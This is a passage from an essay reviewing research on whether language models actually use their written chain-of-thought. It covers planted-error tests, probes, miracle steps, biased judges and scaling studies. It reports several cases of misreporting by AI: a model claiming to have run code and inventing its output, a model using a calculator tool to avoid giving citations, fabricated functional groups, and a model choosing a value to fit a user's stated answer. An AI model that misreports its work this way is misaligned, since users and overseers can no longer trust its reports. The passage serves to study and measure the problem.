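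Users can unintentionally prompt a model to report results it has not computed. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), a study of real chat logs, quotes a user who asked to see the result of some code. The model replied, "Here's the result of running the above code", and then gave plausible but made-up output. In another conversation, a model responded to a similar question by saying that it could not run code.

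### What an execution log can settle

If the log records all tool use and shows no code being run, the model's claim to have run code is false. If there is no log, a reader can at least run the code printed in the response. Ran and colleagues re-examined a published example in which a model reported 3.87 as the output of its code, but the code would have given about 4.63. The original grading marked the response as right because 3.87 was the correct multiple-choice option.

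Even when the log contains a run, the code may not have done what the model described. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on coding requests that no real code could satisfy. In 21% of the hallucinations it recorded, the model confidently supplied code that runs but does not do what the model described. A log would show a successful run in each of these cases, so someone also has to read the code.

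In the system card for a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI repeated its deception tests and added a behaviour called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Judging by the name, the calculator calls were real, and a log would have confirmed them, but the model made them for a purpose other than calculating.

### Corrupting a claim to see whether the answer moves

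Changing 2,876 to 2,976 in the first pens response would show whether the model used that number, but not whether it had calculated it. The guessed cosine would probably pass this test.

Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, ran this test on statements that software can check. They examined reasoning models' claims about functional groups in answering questions about molecules. A functional group is a set of atoms, such as a carboxylic acid, that affects how a molecule reacts. When a model had to produce a molecule from a description, they counted a claim as fabricated if the group was absent from all three of the description, the model's answer and the correct answer.

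On that task, 35% of the traces from Chem-R, a model with 8 billion parameters, contained at least one fabricated group. In one trace, Chem-R described nitrogen atoms in a molecule that has none, then gave the correct molecule as its answer.

To see whether such claims affect the answer, the researchers took about 4,950 responses in which Chem-R had been right, altered the reasoning and had the model write its answer again:

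| Change to the reasoning | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Functional groups replaced by synonyms | 2.3% |
| Functional groups replaced by wrong ones | 7% |
| Whole trace replaced by one about another molecule | About 30% |

Li and colleagues describe the 7% as close to the 2.3% for synonyms, but a gap of 4.7 percentage points is far too big to be chance in a sample this large. The claims apparently had a small effect, and the question had a much larger one. In the 669 correct responses where the researchers could compare the same kind of corruption in both places, a wrong group spoiled 5.1% of the answers when it was in the reasoning and 41.3% when it was in the question.

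Replacing the whole trace with one about a different molecule made about 30% of Chem-R's correct answers wrong, which shows that the reasoning affected the answer in ways that the functional groups don't account for. The other 70% or so stayed correct. A trace about another molecule can mislead the model as well as deprive it of useful text, so the 30% doesn't measure how often Chem-R needed its own reasoning.

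Part of the remaining effect came from drafts of the structure. Chem-R often writes fragments of a molecule in SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a line of characters (ethanol is CCO). Among correct responses with such a draft, replacing it with a valid but wrong structure made 11.4% of answers wrong, compared with 5.7% for wrong functional groups. The figure was almost the same (11.5%) when the trace contained only fragments and never the complete answer, so the model was not simply copying a finished molecule from its reasoning.

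Chem-R used its drafts more than the sentences a chemist would read as its explanation. The model may still have correctly worked out a functional group from the question without using the written claim to reach its answer.

### Calculations that leave no written steps

A model can also calculate a value without writing any steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this when it completed (4 + 5) * 3 with 27, and Dai and Fan found signs of it in much longer counts. Of 80 correct answers for sequences above a model's capacity, 30 had no complete written count. One model, given 198 items, stopped its tally at 93 and wrote, "I'll settle on 198 as my count." A lucky guess is unlikely, since the answer is exactly right and not a round number.

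Dai and Fan also compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, typically thousands, but the median change in how far a model could count was zero.

They trained linear probes on six open-weight models to look for the count in the activations. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the early-layer probes gave the exact number between 69% and 96% of the time for lengths the model could count reliably.

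But changing the count along the probe's direction at that last token almost never changed the answer. Shifting it at every item in the sequence, from the middle layers onward, changed the answer in three of the six models.

The strongest evidence comes from activation patching. The researchers replaced the activations at the last eight to twelve items of one sequence with those from a sequence of a different length, and left the text unchanged. The model then had to count further items. In 10 of 13 new cases, GPT-OSS 20B gave exactly the total it would have reached by continuing from the other sequence's count. Gemma 4 26B did so in 9 of 20 cases and GPT-OSS 120B in 7 of 18. These models kept a running count that appeared nowhere in the text and affected their answers.

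That does not prove that the model that settled on 198 had such a count, because the researchers did not examine its activations. Internal counts also become less accurate as the number of items grows. Beyond a model's capacity, the early layers still carried a weaker signal of the number of items, but no probe could read the exact count. A wrong number with no working shown could therefore be invented or come from a degraded count, and the written reasoning would look the same in both cases.

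Missing steps are stronger evidence that a model skipped a calculation on some tasks than on others. Dai and Fan also had models keep track of four objects through a series of swaps, where each step is easy to write down and refer back to. Switching reasoning on increased the length of history that models could handle by a median factor of 4.6, compared with 1.07 for counting. If a model states where an object ends up after many swaps and its full trace follows none of them, it probably did not work out the location. Missing steps are much weaker evidence when the task is to do a short sum or count a row of identical letters.

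## Judging correct answers that come with wrong steps

Suppose a model writes "3 x 8 = 26" in the pens problem and still answers 19. The step is wrong and the answer is right, so the model may seem to have ignored its own reasoning. That is only one possibility. A trace with a wrong step can end in the right answer in at least five ways, shown here with invented examples:

| How the answer survives | Example | Does it suggest that the model bypassed the step? |
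|---|---|---|
| The error does not matter | "3 x 8 = 24, which is a prime number. 24 - 5 = 19." | No |
| A later repair | "3 x 8 = 26. Wait, 3 x 8 = 24. 24 - 5 = 19." | No |
| Luck | "3 x 8 = 26. The buyer gives 7 away. 26 - 7 = 19." | No |
| A silent correction | "3 x 8 = 26. 24 - 5 = 19." | Yes |
| Another route | "3 x 8 = 26. 26 - 5 = 21. The answer is 19." | Yes |

After a model silently corrects a wrong step, it may still be using the rest of its text. It did not use the 26, but it could have got 19 from the 24 in the next line.

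The text alone doesn't always show whether the mistakes happened to cancel or the model got the answer another way. A model that already had 19 might have written "gives 7 away" to make the subtraction work, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a cosine to fit the user's answer. Changing the numbers in the question would help, because two mistakes that cancel by luck will rarely cancel again.

In most of the tests described so far, researchers planted errors in a model's reasoning. The errors in this section are the models' own, except those caused by deliberately damaged training data.

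### Errors that leave the argument standing

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists checked 174 of the solutions, and two language models debated all of them. The lead author then combined the results into a verdict on each solution's answer and on its first false statement, if it had one.

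Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained an error. The researchers sorted these by what the error did to the argument:

| Role of the error | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired, or part of an abandoned attempt | 8 | The model claimed that a matrix had rank one, then calculated the rank correctly several steps later |
| Side claim | 7 | It misdescribed the phase of a wave when the question asked only for the amplitude |
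| Calculation error that the answer could absorb | 7 | It included the same wrong factor twice, and the two copies multiplied to 1 |
| No valid argument for the answer | 2 | It argued that a frequency falls because an amplitude falls |

Only 1.3% of the correct answers lacked a valid argument. Counting every correct answer with an error in its steps as a failure of reasoning would give a rate of 16%.

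Even those two look like luck. One question was which property of a violin changes when a player puts a mute on the bridge, and in which direction. The model gave a reason that applied to the amplitude. The question was about the frequency, but that also falls. The other question was how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly claimed that every non-zero value occurs exactly twice. The two values it took to be equal are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so its count was correct. Neither error gives any reason to think that the model reached its answer without using the text.

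The counts are uncertain because errors are hard to label. The physicists and the language models agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions. The models wrote these solutions when asked for numbered steps, so the text may be a write-up of reasoning they had already done.

### Miracle steps

Other researchers use a much broader definition of an error. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters by rewarding it only for correct final answers. Four annotators then examined its solutions to competition mathematics problems, looking for correct answers with unsound reasoning. They found six types, and one solution could show several:

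| Type | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Dividing by $x$ without checking that $x$ is not 0 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | 21 | Testing a rule for 1, 2 and 3, then declaring it true for every number |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Writing the correct $x = 1003$ after some confused steps, with no derivation |
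| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be right |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Getting −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value |

Of these 131 labels, 73 are for a missing check, an untested assumption or a rule based on a few cases. Yeadon and colleagues would not have counted most of these, because they did not treat a plausible but unproved claim as false. A model can still rely completely on an argument that has one of these gaps.

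The coincidences can also come from reasoning that the model used throughout. One problem describes a process that flips a point in the $x$-axis, moves it up by 2 and flips it in the $y$-axis. It gives the point's position after six rounds and asks where it started. The model confused single moves with whole rounds, so it undid only two rounds. Its answer was correct because two rounds return any point to where it began:

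$$(x, y) \to (-x,\, 2 - y) \to (x, y)$$

Miracle steps are the best candidates for cases where a model reached its answer by some route other than its written steps. In one description, a model sets up a wrong equation and solves it to get −827, but on the next line writes the correct value, 73, which it can't have got from that equation.

Some examples are less clear. One question asks for all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. The model tried two simple pairs, found that both failed, and then tried $f(n) = n$ and $g(n) = 1$, which was the correct answer. Mang and colleagues call this a miracle step because nothing in the text leads to the third pair. But it could equally be ordinary trial and error, since these functions are also very simple.

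### Did the model remember the answer?

Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could reach its answers without reasoning by having it give only a final answer and collecting its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of the problems where the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% for the other types of unsound solution.

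The researchers think that memorised answers probably explain much of this. The problems are too hard for the model to solve easily, since even with reasoning it got fewer than 20% right on a single attempt. Guessing is also unlikely to succeed so often. Answers in AIME, the American competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. But the researchers accept that their evidence for memorisation is only a correlation.

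The model's candidate answers suggest that recall is not the full explanation. For a problem whose answer is 468, the paper prints 13 candidates, and 12 of them are multiples of 13, including 312, 208, 325 and 1040. Simply remembering 468 would not explain this pattern. It seems more likely that the model picked up some structure from the question and did part of the calculation internally. The list also includes 1040, which is too large to be an AIME answer.

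Under either explanation, the model could reach the answer without the written steps, so which explanation is right matters more for judging the model's ability than for judging its text. But the experiment doesn't show that the model bypassed the steps when it wrote a miracle step, because the correct answer was also available in 63% of the cases without such a jump. Comparing old problems with new ones that the model can't have seen would test the role of memory more directly.

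Mang and colleagues also trained a version of the model with a reward based on the whole solution rather than only the answer. A second model scored each solution against a marking scheme written for that problem. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 in a larger, automatically judged set of solutions. Errors that made no difference to the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions became longer and more detailed.

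This shows that training can change what a model writes, but it is weak evidence that the model stopped using shortcuts. A model that has the answer early could learn to write a more convincing derivation.

### Judges who already know the answer

The automatic judge in that experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the correct answer in its prompt. Its verdicts agreed well with human annotators' verdicts, but Yeadon and colleagues found that knowing the answer can strongly affect how a language model judges the steps before it.

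Eight models checked the physics solutions for errors, with and without seeing the correct answer. When they saw it, they flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions that ended in a wrong answer. They flagged 8 points fewer of the 24 solutions that reached the correct answer despite an error, though this drop could be due to chance. Knowing the correct answer therefore helped the models only when the solution's final answer differed from it.

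In a second test, the researchers gave seven of the judges false reference answers. When the researchers told the judges that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the judges flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer. When the judges had a false answer to compare with a sound solution, they flagged the solution 58 percentage points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge claimed to have found an error in an intermediate step, where the researchers had found none.

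This makes automatic counts of bad reasoning unreliable. A judge may miss an error because the answer is right, or report one that isn't there because the reference answer is wrong. Reference answers can be wrong even when nobody has deliberately falsified them, since Yeadon and colleagues found faulty ones for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely. A judge should therefore assess the steps before it is given the answer.

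### More attempts bring more lucky answers

Researchers often let a model try a problem $N$ times and count it as solved if any attempt is right. As $N$ grows, this measure, called pass@$N$, becomes more likely to count a lucky guess as a solution. On AIME, where each problem has 1,000 possible answers, guessing uniformly at random would solve 23% of problems in 256 attempts and 64% in 1,024.

Mang and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model by rewarding it only for correct answers. By this measure, it solved 57.9% of the 2024 AIME problems in 1,024 attempts. When they also required Gemini to accept the reasoning, the figure fell to 26.7%. Real models don't spread their guesses evenly, so comparing 57.9% with the 64% expected from evenly spread guesses doesn't show that this model was guessing. But after a thousand attempts, a single correct answer is almost no evidence that the reasoning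 that came with it is sound.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 256 solutions per problem from Llama and Qwen models. They compared automatic accuracy, which considers only the final answer, with manual accuracy, which also requires reasoning that human checkers judge sound. Both generally rose with more samples, but the gap between them persisted, even when a reward model picked the best solution. Correct answers with flawed reasoning affected pass@$N$ the most and were more common on harder problems, where a model is more likely to lack a valid method.

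In one example, the answer very much appears to have come from something other than the written steps. Llama 3.1 70B responded to a problem on sets with seven steps, each under a heading. It wrote that it would derive a formula, simplify it and calculate a ratio, but did none of these before giving the correct answer, 245. The model may have remembered the answer, worked it out internally or guessed it.

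These studies call any correct answer with flawed reasoning a "false positive", but the label does not mean that the model ignored its text. In another example, a Qwen model needed the whole-number part of $\sqrt[3]{4} + \sqrt[3]{2} + 1$. It wrote that the sum was about 3.31758, when it is about 3.847, and correctly answered 3. Both values have the whole-number part 3, so the model could easily have used the wrong one to get its answer.

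### Traces that a program can check

Human and automatic judges both make mistakes, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses problems whose solutions a program can check exactly. The problems come from iGSM, a generator of artificial school mathematics questions. Each question states how some quantities depend on others and asks for a total. For example, the number of manatees in each salt marsh might be 3 more than the number of ilea (a part of the gut) in each manatee. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers start again from 0 after 22.

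A valid trace has to pass four checks:

1. It uses only names that it has already defined.
2. It calculates each quantity from the inputs that the problem prescribes.
3. Its arithmetic is correct.
4. It ends with the quantity that the question asks for.

The researchers trained small models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on up to 23. The models differed only in the reasoning they saw in training. Some got clean traces. Others got "swapped" traces from unrelated problems, or traces in which the tokens of the opening sentences were in random order. Their accuracy, in per cent, was:

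| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, because multiplying by zero anywhere in a chain tends to wipe out the rest.

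The swapped traces show most clearly that a model can reach a correct answer without using its written steps. In one problem, a bass has 11 of one kind of bone, a shark has the same number of another kind, and the model had to find the shark's number. It wrote about canned peas and canned broth, set every quantity to 0, and answered 11, which it must have got from the question. But the swapped model could do this only on short problems. It solved nearly all of those with up to four operations, about 30% with eleven and 20% with fifteen. The model trained with no trace did slightly better overall, so the irrelevant text apparently didn't help.

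The shuffled traces are harder to interpret. With 10% of the sentences shuffled, the model matched the clean model, although none of its traces passed the checks. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that a trace can be useful without being a valid derivation. That is right, but "invalid" makes these traces sound worse than they are, because the later sentences stayed intact. Even with 30% shuffled, a five-sentence trace would still end with three readable sentences. The opening sentences often restate given numbers, which the model can probably find in the question. Accuracy on long problems collapsed as the shuffling spread to the rest of the trace, which suggests that the model needed the later steps.

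### Why invalid traces can still lead to the right answer

Even the model with clean training produced more invalid traces as the problems grew longer. They accompanied 0.5% of its correct answers at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. The last figure sounds like strong evidence that the model had stopped using its written steps, but the breakdown of those 750 traces suggests otherwise:

| What went wrong | Traces |
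|---|---|
| A step used the wrong quantity, which had the same value or gave the same result | 234 |
| A step produced a wrong value, which the model later multiplied by zero | 119 |
| A wrong value affected later steps, but the final answer still matched | 20 |
| A step produced a wrong value that the model never used again | 4 |
| The program could not parse the trace | 352 |
| Other errors | 21 |

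The first four rows cover 377 traces in which the arithmetic is correct as written. Someone who followed the text line by line would get the right answer, by luck or because the error did not matter. For example, one trace added 7 to an owl's number of cells instead of its number of organs, but both numbers were 0.

The evidence is less certain for the traces that the program could not parse. In the paper's example, the model defined a lower-case u, which also had the value 0, but then wrote it as a capital U. A human reader could easily follow this. Some of the other 351 traces may contain worse problems, and in a few the model may really have reached its answer without the text.

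Looking only at correct answers also over-represents harmless errors. A trace is not counted if a wrong step makes its answer wrong, and on problems full of zeros many wrong steps leave the answer unchanged. The 31.6% is a good measure of how often a correct answer comes with an invalid derivation, but it greatly overstates how often the model bypassed what it had written. Puduppully and colleagues make no claim about how often such bypassing occurs, and they warn against applying their results directly to frontier models.

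### When the reasoning is right and the answer is wrong

The program in the iGSM study also accepted some traces that ended in wrong answers, mostly because it checks which quantities a step uses but not how the step pairs them. All 20 such traces at 15 operations, and 124 of 132 at 20 operations, combined the right quantities in the wrong way. One multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard.

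Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, both 2026 models, describe a stranger mismatch called "answer thrashing", in which the model works out one value but keeps writing another. In the pens problem, it might calculate that 24 - 5 = 19, write "The answer is 21", note that the answer should be 19, and then write 21 again.

In such a case, something other than the written calculation is determining the value the model writes. A memorised or strongly trained answer could be overriding the one the model had just worked out. That would be the reverse of a miracle step, because the shortcut would produce a wrong answer after sound steps rather than a correct answer after flawed ones. Researchers can't confirm this explanation from the text, but they could test it by finding the internal source of the 21 and suppressing it.

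A 2026 study reports that a solution can sometimes be recovered from a model's activations even when its written reasoning fails. A wrong trace therefore doesn't prove that the model lacked what it needed to solve the problem. But the model may still not have solved the problem itself, since the probe may have computed part of the solution, as it may have done with the short equations.

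## Allowing for task difficulty and model size

A model may answer 19 despite the planted error "3 x 8 = 26" simply because the problem is easy enough to do without writing. The same model might depend completely on its text in a problem with twenty steps that each build on the one before. Interpreting a test result therefore requires knowing how hard the task was for that model.

### How much a single pass can do

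A forward pass can do many computations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Gemma 2 9B, for example, has 42 layers, no matter how long the problem is. As Korbak and colleagues explained, a result can return to an early layer only as a written token. Once the model has written that token, it can use all 42 layers again to work with the result. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the result's depth to zero.

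Their main theorem compares transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates:

$$\mathsf{SIZE}[T(n)] \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}[T(n), \log n, 1]$$

The left side is the set of problems that a circuit with about $T(n)$ gates can solve on inputs of length $n$. The right side is the set of problems that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve if it first writes about $T(n)$ tokens. The $\log n$ is the number of activations at each position in a layer, and the 1 means fixed numerical precision. In the proof, each token the model writes is the output of one gate. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from the text, and the next part of the layer computes the output, which later gates can then use.

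Without written steps, such a transformer can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside a class of such circuits called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether any path connects two points in a network, a problem that probably lies outside this class. Li and colleagues use the problem of working out the final order of five items after a long list of rearrangements.

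The argument has some important limits:

- The number of layers stays fixed while the input grows without end, so the theorem can't say how many steps a particular model can do internally.
- Numerical precision stays fixed too, or grows only slowly with the input.
- The claim that the five-item problem needs written steps rests on a conjecture about circuits that experts widely believe but nobody has proved.
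- The theorem shows that suitable weights exist for each input length. It doesn't show that training would find them, or that one set of weights would work for every length.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the five-item problem. Without written steps, the models mostly got about 20% right, the same as guessing among five items. The researchers trained other models to predict the intermediate results without letting them read those results back. These models did much worse than models that used written steps, so the benefit apparently came from reading the results back, and not just from the extra information in training.

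### Planting errors in easy and hard problems

The theory suggests that written steps should matter more on harder problems. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a study from September 2026, tested this on Gemma 2 9B:

1. Keep only problems that the model answers correctly in at least three written steps.
2. Put an error into one step, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through.
3. Delete everything after that step and let the model continue.
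4. Sort the continuation by what the model did with the error, with a language model judging the unclear cases.

In one example, the step "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8" becomes "She buys 7 more apples. Total = 5 + 7 = 12". The model can ignore the error and write that she has 8 apples. It can correct the error by pointing out that the problem says 3. Or it can follow the error and write that she now has 12 apples, which the study calls error propagation. The results for 21,238 continuations were:

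| Problems | Accuracy before the edits (%) | Ignored (%) | Corrected (%) | Followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

Gemma followed errors about ten times as often on BIG-Bench Hard as on GSM8K. This fits the earlier results for DeepSeek-R1, where probes could read the model's answer early on recall questions but not on graduate-level science questions. Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and followed errors more often on each (12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5%).

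The comparison mixes difficulty with the type of error, however. On GSM8K the researchers changed numbers and operations. On the other two sets they inserted false statements, for instance that a wrong option was clearly correct. They therefore ran the missing combinations, using a set of hard arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard:

| Type of error | Followed on GSM8K (%) | Followed on hard arithmetic (%) |
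|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| False statement | 6.5 | 18.6 |

Gemma followed both types more often on the harder problems. Making a numerical error larger or smaller changed the rate by at most 4 percentage points.

The study also reports that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation its statistical model explains, and error type for only 0.8%. The table shows a less decisive result. Error type made a difference of 46 points on hard arithmetic, while difficulty made a difference of only 12 points for false statements. The calculation also adds the factors one at a time, so the split can depend on their order.

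A comparison within MMLU is more convincing because all the questions have four options and the researchers used the same kinds of error throughout. Gemma followed errors in 7.5% of cases on high-school psychology, where it was 93% accurate, and in 53.7% of cases on the subject called global facts.

The 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Two people labelled a random sample and found that the model followed the error in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the study's own labels. The study's scoring had sometimes marked correct answers as wrong when they were words or option letters. The two labellers' figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the three benchmarks stay in the same order.

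Another weakness is that all seven kinds of edit introduced an error. A model near the limit of its ability might get a hard problem wrong after any interruption, and the study could have measured how often this happens by including harmless edits. However, continuations that followed the error reused more of the inserted words than those that ignored it, which suggests that many of the wrong answers came from the error.

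### Ignored or corrected?

The share of followed errors is more reliable than the split between ignored and corrected ones. The model has followed an error only if its final answer is wrong, which leaves the judge little to interpret. If the answer is right, the judge has to decide whether the model noticed the error. The researchers had the judge reassess 15,336 continuations with right answers, using four versions of its prompt, and the share of ignored errors ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

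In one borderline case, the edited step contained the claim that "not(True)" is true, and Gemma then used the correct value without mentioning the claim. This counts as a correction under the study's main prompt, because Gemma overrode the claim in its calculation, but under the strictest definition of a correction it counts as ignoring the error, because Gemma never mentioned it.

Two annotators agreed on 97.4% of 500 continuations, which shows that people can apply a fixed definition consistently. They put many of the main prompt's "corrections" in the ignored group. But their agreement can't show whether Gemma processed the false step. A model that ignores an edited step may also still use its own steps, since Kang and colleagues' additions showed that the edit itself can make a model disregard a number it would normally use. The 94.5% for GSM8K is therefore weak evidence that Gemma's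 reasoning there is decorative.

### Four boxes and up to 24 swaps

In October 2026, Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, used a task in which the correct effect of every edit is known exactly. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model has to track them through 2 to 24 swaps, writing the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one written arrangement with a different valid one and let the model continue. An example with four swaps, where the edit changes step 2:

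| Step | Boxes swapped | Correct arrangement | Arrangement after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D | A B C D |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | B A D C | C A D B (edited) |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | D A B C | D A C B |
| 4 | 2 and 4 | D C B A | D B C A |

A model that works from the written arrangement ends with D B C A, while one that recovers ends with D C B A. Any other arrangement is simply wrong.

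Xin ran 25 open-weight models on 1,800 problems each. In one condition, the models had to answer without writing any steps, where random guessing gives the right arrangement 1 time in 24, or 4.2%. The results for the chat versions of Qwen3, with their thinking mode switched off, were:

| Size | Two swaps, no steps (%) | Four or more swaps, no steps (%) | Steps correct up to the edit point (%) | Followed the edit (%) |
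|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.7 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 17.8 |
| 1.7B | 23.3 | 5.0 | 93.4 | 85.4 |
| 4B | 46.3 | 4.8 | 96.2 | 91.3 |
| 8B | 44.7 | 5.1 | 88.8 | 94.1 |
| 14B | 58.3 | 3.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 |

The base versions, which lacked the later chat training, went from 16% at 0.6B to 97% at 14B. Gemma 3 rose from 27% at 1B to 98% at 12B, and Llama 3 from 7% at 1B to 73% at 8B.

In the twelve models that could do the task with written steps, direct answers were on average no better than guessing once there were four or more swaps. Theory alone doesn't guarantee this, because Li and colleagues' proof concerns five items, and rearrangements of four have a simpler structure that circuits of fixed depth can handle. A large enough transformer could in principle track four boxes through any number of swaps without writing out steps, but these models apparently hadn't learned to.

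A model could recover from the edit by redoing one swap, because the correct arrangement from the step before is still in the text and the edited line still names its swap. Xin argues that the model would have to silently redo every earlier swap. No model recovered in more than 6% of cases, and this result is stronger because recovery required far less than Xin suggests.

### Following an edit takes skill

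Xin concludes that larger models rely more on what they write. But a model has to perform every remaining swap correctly to count as following the edit, so a weak model can fail even if it relies on the text completely. Suppose a small model always works from the arrangement it has just written, and gets each swap right 90% of the time. If eight swaps remain after the edit, it will reach the predicted answer in only

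$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

of cases. Across the 25 models, the share that followed the edit was almost perfectly correlated with the share whose steps were correct up to the edit point ($r = 0.99$).

Xin tried to allow for this by looking only at problems where the model's steps had been correct before the edit. Qwen3 0.6B then followed the edit 39% to 44% of the time, and 14B still did so 97% to 100% of the time. The restriction accounts for mistakes before the edit but not after it. A better correction would be to divide these rates by how often the model completes the same remaining swaps from an unedited arrangement.

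The failures suggest that small models use their text too. When Qwen3 0.6B didn't follow the edit, it mostly produced another wrong arrangement or an invalid answer, and it recovered in only 3% to 4% of cases. It should have recovered far more often if it had been tracking the boxes internally and ignoring its text. The rise from 18% to 99.6% is therefore probably due mostly to larger models being better at swapping. The study's most secure result is that the capable models worked from their written arrangements.

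### Why larger models seemed to use their text less

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues had found what looks like the opposite. They compared a series of Anthropic chat models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, asking each one the same questions with and without written reasoning. Their measure was the share of questions with the same answer both times:

$$U = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{answer without reasoning} = \text{answer with reasoning}\right]$$

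where $D$ is the set of questions. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. Models below 13 billion gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, and on six of the sets it changed their answers less often too. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, the share of unchanged answers rose with model size, and it was higher on easier problems. Lanham and colleagues suggested that people who need faithful reasoning might have to choose a less capable model, especially for easy tasks.

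Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models. They found a similar pattern in some of them, but the turning point was not always at 13 billion parameters. In Llama 2, answers changed less often as size increased from 7 billion parameters, and in the Pythia family the turning point was around 1 billion. On addition, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 changed its answers most for both two-digit and three-digit numbers, so the turning point did not depend on difficulty, although a small shift would have been hard to detect with only three sizes of Llama 2.

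Their main objection was that the measure follows accuracy. Two correct answers to the same question always match. If a model gets a share $a$ right with reasoning and $b$ right without, then

$$U \ge a + b - 1$$

Lanham and colleagues' model answered 96% of the easy science questions correctly both with and without written reasoning. At least 92% of its answers therefore had to match between the two conditions, whether or not it relied on the reasoning it wrote.

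Some small models also score high for an unrelated reason, because they tend to choose the same letter whatever the question. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the options, asking again without reasoning, and dividing by the share of questions $N$ on which the model chose the same letter as before:

$$U_{\text{normalised}} = \frac{U}{N}$$

After this correction, accuracy with reasoning explained 74% of the variation in the score, up from 2.5%. The paper argues that this strong link is a reason to doubt that the measure captures faithfulness.

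The correction probably creates much of that link. With four options, a model that always picks A has $U = 1$ and $N = 1$, for a score of 1. A model that knows every answer also has $U = 1$, but its letter changes when the correct option moves, so $N$ is about 0.25 and the score is about 4. The 74% is therefore weaker evidence against Lanham and colleagues' original measure than it seems. The objection still holds, because the original measure also has to rise when a model gets nearly everything right both with and without written reasoning.

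Accuracy also complicates newer methods. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested several detectors against human labels from FaithCoT-Bench. Predicting that reasoning is unfaithful whenever the answer is wrong gave an AUC of 0.696, at least as good as every specially designed metric. A language model acting as a judge did better, at 0.782. Among wrong answers, which accounted for 69% of the unfaithful cases, none of the metrics clearly beat chance.

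### Needing less text without using less

Xin offers a way to reconcile the results. A larger model can do without the written reasoning when it can solve the task internally. If the task takes more sequential steps than any single forward pass can perform, the model has to do the calculation in the text, and a capable model uses that text consistently.

This is largely right, but the studies also measured different things. Lanham and colleagues' comparison shows whether the model needs its text, while Xin's edits show whether the model uses it. A model that needs its text less can still use it just as much. Qwen3 14B could solve 58% of the two-swap problems without writing anything, so it had little need for written steps on them. But it failed to follow the edit in only about 7 of the 1,800 problems overall. Even if all 7 were among the 300 two-swap problems, it followed at least 97% of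 the edits there. Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern on Cox and colleagues' anachronism questions.

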